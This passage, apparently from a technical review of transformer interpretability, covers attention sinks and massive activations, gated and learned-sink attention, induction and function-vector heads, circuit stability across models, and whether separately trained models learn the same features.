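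GPT-2 differs from the newer models in the last column, probably because it encodes position differently. Llama and Mistral encode position only inside the attention heads, by rotating queries and keys, so if every token in a text is the same, every position has the same residual-stream vector. Gu and colleagues prove this and add that all the positions then have massive activations, so attention spreads across them. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, which keeps the first token distinct.

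Instruction tuning changed the ratio by about one percentage point or less in three Llama models and lowered it from 97.5% to 88.3% in Mistral. Sinks also appeared in the 14-million-parameter Pythia. These studies found sinks in Llama and OPT, both built by Meta, and in MPT, Falcon, Pythia, GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen, which come from six other developers. Finding sinks in models from all seven developers puts an upper bound of 35% on the share of exceptions, but all of these models use ordinary softmax attention, so the bound is weak evidence about newer designs.

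Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters to find out when sinks emerge. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, after 1 to 2 billion tokens. They were weaker with a low learning rate and absent with too little training data. Moderate weight decay strengthened them, raising the sink ratio from 15% with no decay to 41% at a setting of 0.5, but at 5.0 the sinks vanished and the model predicted text badly.

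Sinks can form on tokens other than the first. Gu and colleagues trained a model to predict only what followed a five-token prefix, and let the prefix tokens attend to one another in both directions. Sinks then appeared among the prefix tokens instead. The sink's usual position therefore depends on the training task as well as the architecture.

### From a massive activation to a sink

In ordinary pre-norm models, massive activations are a convenient way to form a sink. In the Llama and Qwen models tested, over 98% of vocabulary entries develop them when they come first in a text, but Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that they rarely do so later. Most of the exceptions in first position were rare characters from low-resource scripts, whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. This fits the newline experiment, since almost any token can serve as the sink if it comes first.

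Normalization makes these tokens nearly identical, so the key that a head computes for the sink barely changes from text to text. This key lies in a space of one or two dimensions, while ordinary keys range over many more. A head has a sink if its queries lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys; otherwise, its attention depends on the text.

This mechanism explains how attention sinks and massive activations occur together in existing models. It doesn't establish whether a model needs massive activations to form sinks. Testing that requires training models without massive activations.

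### Changing one design choice at a time

Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models based on Llama on a public web dataset. Each model differed from the baseline in one respect. They report a budget of 100 billion tokens per model, but the settings they list, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, amount to 10 billion.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
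|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (pre-norm, heads of dimension 128) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich with query-key normalization | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads of dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich normalization rescales the output of each block as well as its input. It cut the largest activation to about a seventh, but the sink ratio hardly changed. The query-key variant keeps the output normalization but normalizes only the queries and keys on the input side. It lowered the largest activation to 92, below the threshold of 100 for a massive activation, but 42% of heads still had sinks.

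DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately. Ordinary normalization turns (3,000, 1) into about (1.41, 0.0005), so the huge coordinate almost erases the other. Applying tanh to each coordinate gives (1, 0.76), so a huge coordinate can no longer make different vectors nearly identical. The model with DynamicTanh produced no very large values, but it had more sinks than the baseline. Its attention patterns showed that it still used the first token as a sink, through some other mechanism.

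Computing the training loss only from position 1,024 onwards produced the opposite separation, cutting the sink ratio to 13.0% and raising the largest activation tenfold. Training on twice as many tokens raised the sink ratio to 63.3% but halved the largest activation to 1,848. Removing weight decay lowered the sink ratio and tripled the largest activation.

These results are good evidence that sinks and massive activations are separate effects, and that they usually occur together because of pre-norm. Sinks can form without massive activations, and a model with large activations may have few sinks. The table gives one value per design and doesn't show how results vary between seeds, so a difference such as 46.0% against 44.7% means little. A fall in activation size from 3,818 to 92 with sinks almost intact is much harder to attribute to chance.

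The head-dimension result supports the geometric explanation. A head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from all the others, and eight is very few. Smaller heads also shrink the attention block, which might itself weaken sinks. But when Sun and colleagues kept the block the same size by using 512 heads of dimension 8, the ratio was still only 11.0%, compared with 52.1% for 16 heads of dimension 256.

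The feed-forward block is an efficient way to produce massive activations, but not the only one. In Llama and Qwen, it amplifies certain tokens in a single step. Replacing it with a single linear layer still gave a sink ratio of 58.9% and a peak activation of 688, and replacing it with more attention gave 73.9% and 637. The models with these replacements built up their large values gradually over many layers.

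Sun and colleagues also suggest that the sink ratio indicates how well training is going, since poor settings often lowered it. But a high ratio is at best a loose sign of a well-trained model, because their own data include clear exceptions. For example, keeping the learning rate high throughout training raised the ratio to 56.8% but worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7.

### Giving heads a way to output nothing

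If heads use sinks to avoid adding irrelevant information, another way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. Gated attention provides one. It multiplies a head's output y by a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate:

y′ = σ(Wx) ⊙ y

Here x is the current token's vector, W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. A gate near zero makes the head's output for that token close to zero, regardless of which tokens the head attends to.

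In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues tested gating on models trained with up to 3.5 trillion tokens. In a 15-billion-parameter model, gating cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94. Shangwen Sun and colleagues then varied what the gate depends on.

| Gate depends on | Separate gate value for each | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
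|---|---|---|---|---|
| current vector | coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| current vector | head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| current vector | token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| nothing (fixed after training) | coordinate | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| position in the text | not specified | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| original token embedding | not specified | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Sinks nearly disappear only when the gate depends on the current vector and each head has its own gate. This suggests that an ordinary model uses sinks in place of such a gate to control each head according to the context. One gate shared by all heads cut the largest activation by a factor of twelve but the sink ratio by only a third. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues had found that applying the gate to the values alone reduced the average largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left a first-token share of 29.7%.

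*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) gives a more detailed account of why the gate works. When many tokens attend to the same sink, they all receive a similar contribution, which creates a shared pattern in the head outputs. The gate breaks up this pattern because it varies from token to token. It also reduces the gradient that reaches the sink's value vector during training. In a gated 1-billion-parameter Qwen model, patterns closely aligned with the sink kept 74.0% of their standardized strength after the gate, while weakly aligned patterns kept 94.5%. Both kept less than 5% of their raw strength, so the gate shrinks almost everything, and its selective effect on sinks appears only after correcting for overall scale.

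### Learned sink terms

The learned softmax term in GPT-OSS gives heads a different way out. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) writes out a formula of this kind. With b for a head's learned number and s(i) for the score of token i, the token's attention weight is

a(i) = exp(s(i)) / [exp(b) + exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(T))]

The extra term behaves like an invisible token with a score of b and a value of zero, so it can absorb attention without adding anything to the output.

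*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is also a kind of gate. If Z is the sum of the exponentials for the real tokens, the formula equals the ordinary softmax weight multiplied by

Z / (Z + exp(b)) = σ(ln Z − b)

Suppose exp(b) is 9 and three tokens all have a score of 0. Then Z is 3 and the gate is 3/12, so the head's output shrinks to a quarter of its size. If one token instead has a score of 5, Z is about 150 and the gate is 0.94, so the head keeps almost its full output. The head therefore contributes little unless a token matches. Unlike the gate in Qiu and colleagues' design, this one depends only on the head's own scores and scales all coordinates of the head's output equally.

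A learned sink term only partly removes ordinary sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of the GPT-OSS design in which the term absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the term out of their final model, partly for this reason.

Xiao and colleagues had earlier found a similar result with a 160-million-parameter model trained with b fixed at zero. Its perplexity was 29,214 without the opening tokens, 19.90 with the first one and 18.01 with the first four, so it still relied on them heavily. Real tokens can easily outweigh a fixed term. With 1,000 earlier tokens, they keep almost half the attention even if every one has a score of −7. A second model, trained with a learned placeholder token at the start of every text, needed only that token to reach 18.01.

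These results complicate the claim that sinks exist because attention weights must sum to one. Heads still use the first token as a sink when the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. But sinks disappear in sigmoid attention, where raising one token's score doesn't change the weights of the others, so competition between tokens may matter more than the exact sum.

### Tests of newer attention designs

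Developers now combine gates with other changes. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and gated attention in the other 24. The linear attention layers, like the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5, have no attention weights, so sinks are undefined in them. Kimi K3 also replaces the plain sum of the residual stream with attention residuals, a learned weighted average of earlier layers' outputs.

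In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) tested these ideas in four models of about a million parameters, with three seeds each. The models had to find a value hidden in a sequence of 96 symbols.

| Design | First-token share (± spread across seeds) | Average largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 31.6% ± 19.8 | 74.9 |
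| Softmax with a gate | 26.1% ± 17.5 | 36.2 |
| Three linear layers to one gated | 18.3% ± 10.3 | 97.9 |
| The same with attention residuals | 20.2% ± 18.0 | 38.9 |

The gate halved the largest activations and attention residuals cut them by 60%, but neither clearly changed the sinks. This is further evidence that large activations and sinks are separable. Part of the 60% reduction follows from the design of attention residuals, however, because they take an average, which cannot exceed the largest value it includes.

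The comparison of sinks is inconclusive. Across three seeds of the plain softmax model, the share of attention on the first token was 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, a wider spread than the difference between any two designs. The gate also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the large gated model. Rizwan and colleagues therefore treat the result as a failure to train the gate properly, not as evidence against gating. The two models with linear layers never learned the task.

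Their clearest result came from changing the training objective. The main models had to predict every symbol as well as answer the question. When the researchers trained the softmax model only on the answer, its first-token share fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, and the spread across seeds almost disappeared. Gu and colleagues removed sinks by changing only the attention function, so the researchers' conclusion that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink is too strong. Sinks more likely need both a training task with many positions where nothing is worth attending to and an attention function that makes tokens compete. The result may not hold for a model that performs well, because both versions of the model answered only about a third of the questions correctly, and returning any value from the text would have scored a quarter.

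### Do released models fit?

Released models provide a harder test because they differ in many ways at once.

OLMo 2 fits the from-scratch experiments best. It has no massive activations, and the experimental model with a similar normalization layout had a peak activation of only 92. Based on that experiment, OLMo 2 should also have attention sinks, but a search for large activations cannot confirm this.

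Gemma is the clearest exception. Gemma 2 and 3 both use sandwich normalization, yet Chen and colleagues measured a maximum of 157,696 in Gemma 2 27B and 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B.

A rough calculation supports the view that the learned scale in the output normalization is responsible. With 4,096 coordinates, normalization alone limits each coordinate to √4,096 = 64, so a model with 64 blocks could add at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 to any coordinate. Gemma 3 27B is larger than this example, but not by enough to explain a peak 170 times as high, so its scales must be far above one. Sun and colleagues leave the scale out of their formula because the weight matrix that follows an input normalization can absorb it. No matrix follows an output normalization, so its scale directly multiplies what the block adds to the residual stream. Output normalization therefore limits activations only if training keeps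 the scales small, as it apparently did in the experimental models. The prediction that output normalization keeps activations small does not transfer to Gemma.

Qwen3.5 has unusually small activations for a recent family, as gated attention would produce. Kim and colleagues report that Qwen adopted the gate in another model, Qwen3-Next, which makes it a plausible explanation but does not establish that Qwen3.5 uses it. Even if Qwen3.5's full-attention layers have the gate, three quarters of the model's layers use Gated DeltaNet, so either change could be responsible. In Rizwan and colleagues' small models, the design with linear layers had larger activations than plain softmax attention, which slightly favours the gate as the explanation. Measuring the sink ratio in Qwen3.5's full-attention layers would help test this, because an effective gate should bring the ratio close to zero.

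GPT-OSS 20B has a learned sink term but still reaches a maximum activation of 43,008, so engineers cannot count on such a term to keep activations small. This is consistent with the experiments, since the model otherwise uses ordinary pre-norm and the learned term may leave first-token sinks in place.

### Rival explanations of what sinks are for

Most researchers explain sinks as a way for a head to do nothing. The short value vectors in Llama 3 and the effect of gates both support this view. Another explanation is that the model stores information in the sink for later tokens to collect. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes the two in image models by dividing the length of the sink's value vector by the average length for other tokens. A ratio of at most 0.2 indicates a head that does nothing, and a ratio of at least 0.5 indicates one that broadcasts information.

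The staging-area account does not easily explain sinks on the first token in decoder-only language models, because that token can attend only to itself and so cannot gather information from the rest of the text. It could broadcast a constant or its own identity, but little else. The account is more plausible for sinks on later tokens, such as punctuation, and for image models in which every token can attend to every other.

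Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text. They observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to recent tokens, and they propose that the first token absorbs attention that would have gone to distant ones. As evidence, they report that the sink ratio fell to 1.2% when they restricted the training loss to positions 2,048 to 4,096. However, they measured the ratio on texts of 64 tokens, at positions where these models were never trained to predict tokens. Sinks might still be present at the later positions, and measuring the ratio there would show whether the models had stopped using them.

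Researchers also disagree about whether massive activations cause attention sinks or the reverse. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as coming first, with normalization turning them into a convenient key for sinks. Kim and colleagues cite a study with the opposite account, in which sinks come first and training enlarges their activations in response to the gradients they collect from other tokens. The models with sinks but no massive activations are compatible with both accounts, since sandwich normalization and DynamicTanh could block that growth. The model with few sinks and a peak activation of 38,470 is harder to reconcile with the second account, unless its sinks were outside the 64 tokens the researchers examined.

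## Attention heads and circuits: the same behaviour by the same or different means

Attention sinks mostly occur in heads that have nothing useful to add at a given token. When a head does contribute, researchers can often describe the operation it performs, such as finding an earlier copy of the current word, and check whether other developers' models have heads that do the same. The best evidence from such comparisons concerns induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

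### How an induction head works

Suppose a story has a character called Zorblat. The tokenizer splits the invented name into "Zor" and "blat", and the model has read five tokens so far:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Zor | blat | slept | while | Zor |

The next token should be "blat", but the model can't have learned this in training because the name is new. Two attention heads in different layers can find that token in the text.

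1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token into the residual stream. The vector at position 2 now records that "Zor" came just before "blat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 looks for a token that came just after "Zor". Position 2 matches, so the head attends to it and raises the score of "blat" as the next token.

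The second head depends on the first head's output, so this mechanism takes at least two layers. It works for any pair of tokens, so it is easy to test on meaningless text. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt gave 12 models sequences of 50 random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat. A head's induction score is the share of its attention in the second copy that goes to the token that followed the current token in the first copy. Grammar and memorized facts can't help with random tokens, so a high score is good evidence of induction.

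Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that these heads are important. According to Yin and Steinhardt, they tracked small attention-only models with one to three layers through training. Induction heads emerged as the models became better at using a long context, and removing the heads weakened this ability. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, cite the same work for the finding that induction heads emerge after roughly 2 to 5 billion training tokens in models of all sizes. They also found that the heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the Pythia models they studied. Trott's previous-token heads began to form at about that point too, which would be expected if the two kinds of head work together.

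Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models: seven sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They found induction heads in all three families, generally in the early-middle layers. With only three developers in the sample, the upper bound on the share of exceptions is 63%, but Olsson and colleagues had already found induction heads in many other transformers.

### Disagreement over in-context learning

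In-context learning usually means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late". Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many researchers took their result to mean that induction heads also explain learning from examples.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with another candidate, function-vector heads. Each such head's output encodes the task, such as "give the opposite", and adding that output to a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task. To find these heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer revealed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

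Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlap. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, 5% to 15% of the top induction heads were also top function-vector heads. The two scores are still correlated, and the top heads of one kind are typically around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. Ablating induction heads therefore also removes some of the function-vector mechanism. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads with the highest induction scores but spared the top function-vector heads, then did the reverse.

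In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads reduced it substantially, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, Pythia 70M, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, but the two findings can both be right because they concern different abilities.

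Crosbie and Shutova reached the opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). Ablating as few as 1% of induction heads substantially reduced few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to mixed heads, which both perform induction and gather task information. But when Crosbie and Shutova blocked only the induction pattern in some heads, performance fell about as far as when they removed those heads entirely. That is harder to explain as a side effect of losing task information, although a mixed head might gather that information through the same attention links. Yin and Steinhardt also spared the mixed heads in their own test, so they measured whether pure induction heads matter and left open how much induction contributes in the mixed ones.

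Induction heads and function-vector heads appear to be linked in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them later, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism. Some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, however, so this can't be the only way they form.

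The evidence on function vectors across families is thinner. Llama 2 7B, the only Llama model in the study, had very low function-vector scores compared with most of the other models, possibly because of its architecture. Adding function vectors still restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B. The mechanism seems to exist across families, but its strength varies.

The term "induction head" now covers several operations. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy concepts several tokens long, and lists others that match longer sequences or encode semantic relations. Some researchers also classify function-vector heads as induction heads. A claim that another model family "has induction heads" therefore needs to specify which kind. Testing a model on a repeated random sequence detects only token copying.

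### Induction without attention heads

Mamba is a language model with no attention heads at all. Like the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5, it carries information forward in a running memory of fixed size. At each token, a Mamba layer first mixes the current input with the three before it, an operation called a convolution, and then updates its memory:

h(i) = F(c(i)) · h(i−1) + G(c(i))

Here c(i) is the mixed input at token i, F controls how much of the old memory remains and G determines what the layer adds. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked how such a model could continue a repeated sequence.

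They worked backwards from the output. They ran the 130-million-parameter Mamba on a sequence like the Zorblat example and on a copy with a different token in place of "blat". They took the memory just before the second "Zor" from the altered run and inserted it into the original run, one layer at a time. The score for "blat" fell most when they did this at layer 17 of 24, less at layer 20, and hardly at all in most other layers.

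Next, they looked for where the information had entered layer 17's memory and found that it was at the token after "blat", which is "slept" in the example. Replacing what the convolution took from either "Zor" or "blat" at that token had a large effect, so the layer evidently combines the two tokens there and stores the pair. When "Zor" appears again, the model retrieves "blat" from the stored pair.

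A transformer uses a previous-token head to combine the pair at "blat", whereas Mamba uses a convolution to combine it one position later. The convolution already has access to both tokens at "blat", so the architecture doesn't require the delay, and Wang and colleagues cannot explain it. They saw the same preference for the later position in early work on a second task.

On Trott's axes, the functional match is good and the relational match is reasonable, since both models first bind neighbouring tokens and then look the pair up. Relative depth matches less well, because layer 17 is about 70% of the way through Mamba, whereas induction heads are generally in the early-middle layers of transformers. Wang and colleagues compared the two circuits only qualitatively.

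They did measure the similarity of the models' SAE latents. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of Mamba and of Pythia 160M, ran both models on a million tokens, and recorded when each latent was active. For each Pythia latent, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the latent with the most correlated activity. To see how much of any mismatch was due to the architecture, they repeated the search with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

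| What Pythia's latents were matched with | Average correlation with the best match |
|---|---|
| random activity, equally sparse | below 0.2 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia from another seed | 0.725 |
| the same Pythia, new SAEs | 0.806 |

The average best-match score between latents is only 0.044 lower between Pythia and Mamba than between two Pythia models trained with different seeds. Two sets of SAEs trained on the same model fall 0.194 short of a perfect match, so much of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba comes from the SAEs. For over 60% of Pythia's latents, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the other Pythia. Matching latents also tended to lie at the same relative depth, with layer 6 of 12 in Pythia corresponding to about layer 12 of 24 in Mamba.

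The result is impressive for such different architectures, but several features of the test favour a match. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so the search had about 590,000 candidates in Mamba and only 295,000 in the other Pythia, and a larger pool tends to contain a better best match. Mamba and Pythia also share a tokenizer and a training dataset, which Llama and Qwen do not. This matters because the latents with correlations close to 1 were mostly very simple ones that respond to individual tokens. More complex latents matched less closely, even between two seeds of Pythia. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of architecture well, but latents from different commercial families could match less closely for other reasons.

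Individual neurons matched much less well than SAE latents. Fewer than 15% of Pythia's neurons had a correlation above 0.4 with any neuron in Mamba, while over 55% of its SAE latents had a correlation above 0.7 with a Mamba latent. How similar the two models appear therefore depends heavily on which units are compared.

### Two task circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia

Induction is useful on almost any text. Researchers have also worked out circuits for much narrower tasks, and the best known is indirect object identification. After "When Ana and Luis reached the station, Ana handed a ticket to", a model should predict "Luis". The circuit that researchers originally found in GPT-2 Small solves this with several types of head. Tigges and colleagues looked for it in Pythia and found three main steps:

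1. Induction heads, and in most sizes heads that detect duplicates, register that "Ana" appears twice.
2. Other heads use this information to steer later attention away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Luis", and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a name that has already appeared.

Most of this matches GPT-2, but the copy-suppression heads have the opposite effect on the task. In GPT-2 they lower the score of the correct name, which hurts performance. In Pythia both names already have high scores by the time these heads act, so the heads suppress the more frequent one. That name is the wrong answer, so suppressing it helps performance. The heads follow the same rule in both families, but an ablation test that measured only accuracy would have classified them as different components.

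Tigges and colleagues also followed the circuit through training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each released with 154 checkpoints. Individual heads changed roles. In Pythia 160M, head 6 of layer 4 acted as a name mover from about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5 stopped advancing numbers and weekdays by one near the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 began doing so.

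The sequence of steps stayed the same through these changes. For each step, the researchers divided the effect of disrupting the expected heads by the effect of disrupting everything that could influence the next step. The ratios stayed fairly constant through training and were generally above 50%, with over 70% for the final step. This is good evidence for a stable algorithm, but other components could account for up to half of the effect at some steps. Pythia 160M lacked the duplicate-detecting heads, so even models of different sizes within the family differ a little. Tigges and colleagues caution that more complex tasks may allow more varied solutions, and that they tested only Pythia.

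How models compare numbers seems to vary more between families. In the greater-than task, a model reads that a war lasted from 1732 to 17__ and should fill in a number above 32. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small does most of this in two attention heads, while Pythia 160M uses five heads and a feed-forward component in its last two layers. Size can't explain the difference, since both models have 12 layers of 12 heads.

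The feed-forward component in Pythia is not specific to numbers. On the paper's measure, it contributed 0.55 and 0.35 to two versions of the number task, and 0.50 to 0.57 to three versions of subject-verb agreement. Pythia's final layer also contained six heads with identifiable roles in particular tasks, and GPT-2 had no equally clear counterpart.

Comparing two models is not enough to attribute the difference to their families. Tigges and colleagues mention that earlier work on the greater-than task, in models other than Pythia, also found relevant feed-forward blocks, so the very narrow circuit in GPT-2 may partly result from the method used to find it. A Pythia model trained from a different seed might also distribute the computation differently among its components.

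### How much heads vary between seeds

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how much attention heads vary between models that differ only in their random seed. They trained 26 designs of small GPT-style models from scratch, repeating the training 50 times for each design with up to eight layers and five times for each 12-layer design. They then matched each head to the head in the same layer of another model of the same design whose attention patterns over 100 prompts were most similar, as measured by cosine similarity.

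In a typical eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were also the least like their neighbours, so a head without an exact counterpart has fewer good substitutes there. Instability grew with model depth and prompt length. Allowing a head to match one in any other layer raised the similarity only slightly.

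Switching the training algorithm from Adam to AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the rest of the update, made the heads more stable and hardly changed predictive performance. A training setting that barely affects predictive performance can therefore affect how well a model's heads match another model's, and developers don't all choose the same settings.

Attention sinks may inflate these similarities. Suppose two heads both give 80% of their attention to the first token, and one gives the remaining 20% to the verb while the other gives it to the subject. Their cosine similarity is 0.94, even though the informative part of their attention does not overlap. A score of 0.70 in the middle layers could therefore hide larger differences. Removing the first token before comparing the patterns would reduce this effect.

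Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream varied less between seeds than the heads that write to it. They measured the residual stream with a different statistic, which is unaffected by rotations of the activation space, so its scores are not directly comparable with those for the heads. The finding is still plausible, because Tigges and colleagues also saw heads exchange roles while the overall computation stayed the same.

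### Circuits that vary within one model

Researchers need to know that a circuit stably describes one model before they compare it between families. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions. Their five main models were two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B.

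For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much every component contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components that made this cut for at least half of its prompts. From this they computed two quantities:

- Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt has 20 important components and 18 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 90%.
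- The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

They did this for whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and for individual neurons, estimating importance with two standard methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Unit | Median reuse (EAP-IG / RelP) | Specificity gap in points (EAP-IG / RelP) |
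|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| Neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components recur across prompts, but removing the circuit for one task, such as addition, harms other tasks about as much as removing their own circuits does. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task but change almost completely between prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of SAE latents behaved much like the neuron circuits.

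The model's structure accounts for part of this. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one feed-forward block, which makes 234 components. A circuit made of the top 10% has about 23 of them. Under EAP-IG, over 90% of the components in the Gemma circuits were feed-forward blocks, so a circuit for almost any task contains most of the model's 26 feed-forward blocks, and any two such circuits must overlap heavily. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were heads, one of which was an attention sink.

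The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components shared by two circuits divided by the number in either. Overlap averaged 0.23 for the same task under the two methods, but 0.56 for two different tasks under EAP-IG. If one team maps a circuit in Llama with EAP-IG and another maps it in Qwen with RelP, a mismatch is almost no evidence that the families differ.

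A match can be equally uninformative. Two families may both appear to use late feed-forward blocks for addition only because they use those blocks for everything. A useful comparison would have to show that the addition circuits in two models are more alike than the addition circuit in one and an unrelated circuit in the other. Researchers can't make this comparison for neuron circuits, because the set of neurons changes from one prompt to the next, so there is no definite set to look for in a second model.

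Addition was a partial exception. Ablating components that were in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This makes addition a better candidate for cross-family comparison than most of the tasks Li and Subramani tried.

### Do simple operations transfer better?

Induction heads fit Trott's prediction that mechanisms which work on token sequences and directly help next-token prediction will generalize best. Successor heads, which turn "Thursday" into "Friday" or 11 into 12, fit it too. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports them in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to at least 12 billion parameters. The two narrower circuits transferred less cleanly between GPT-2 and Pythia. One showed a reversed effect, and the other's components were spread differently.

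This pattern supports Trott's prediction, but the comparisons apply different standards. Researchers count induction as present if some head passes a functional test, whereas they call the greater-than circuits different because the number and type of components differ. Mamba's induction circuit would also count as different from a transformer's if judged by its components in the same way. Name moving counts as transferring from GPT-2 to Pythia if the test is functional. Simple operations could therefore appear to transfer better largely because they have simple tests.

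Function-vector heads also fit the prediction poorly. They represent whole tasks, form late in training and seem more abstract than induction heads, yet Yin and Steinhardt found evidence of them in all three families. These heads fit the prediction if "directly helpful for prediction" includes inferring a task from context, but the prediction then rules out much less.

A fair test would choose several mechanisms in advance, rank them by how much they improve prediction on ordinary text, and look for all of them in the same families with the same method. It would also need several seeds per family where developers release them. The prediction would be wrong if name moving and number comparison matched between families as closely as induction did, relative to each mechanism's own seed baseline.

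A stronger version of the claim is that the training objective determines the mechanism as well as the behaviour. A capable transformer that continues repeated random sequences without any induction heads would be evidence against this. Models like Qwen3.5 are a sensible place to look for one, since their running-memory layers could take over one or both steps.

Changing the training data would test the cause more directly. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn operations in order of how often the data require them, which would explain why components emerge at similar token counts in every size of Pythia. If so, a model trained on text with few repetitions should develop induction heads late or not at all. If the heads emerged at the usual token count anyway, their usefulness for prediction could not be why they are so widespread.

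## Whether separately trained models learn the same features

Induction heads could be widespread even if language models had little else in common. A broader question is whether separately trained models represent the same properties of text, such as being about medicine or coming just after a comma. Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a property that a model represents. Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits, but researchers use the word for at least three different claims about features.

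### Three claims about features

- Neurons match: for a neuron in one model, the other model has a neuron that responds to the same text. A neuron here is one hidden unit of a feed-forward block. The usual measure is the correlation between the two neurons' activations over many tokens.
- SAE latents match: an SAE trained on one model has the same dictionary entries as an SAE trained on the other. Researchers look for each latent's best match, using either the correlation of the latents' activity or, if both SAEs describe the same model, the cosine similarity of their directions.
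- Spaces match: both models arrange texts or concepts in the same geometric pattern, even if no single neuron or latent corresponds. Researchers test this with representational similarity measures, which ignore rotations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), for example, lists the distances between all pairs of items in each model and correlates the two lists.

Two spaces can match perfectly when their neurons do not. Suppose two models each have two neurons and read the same four texts:

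| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| formal, past tense | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| formal, present tense | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| informal, past tense | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| informal, present tense | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

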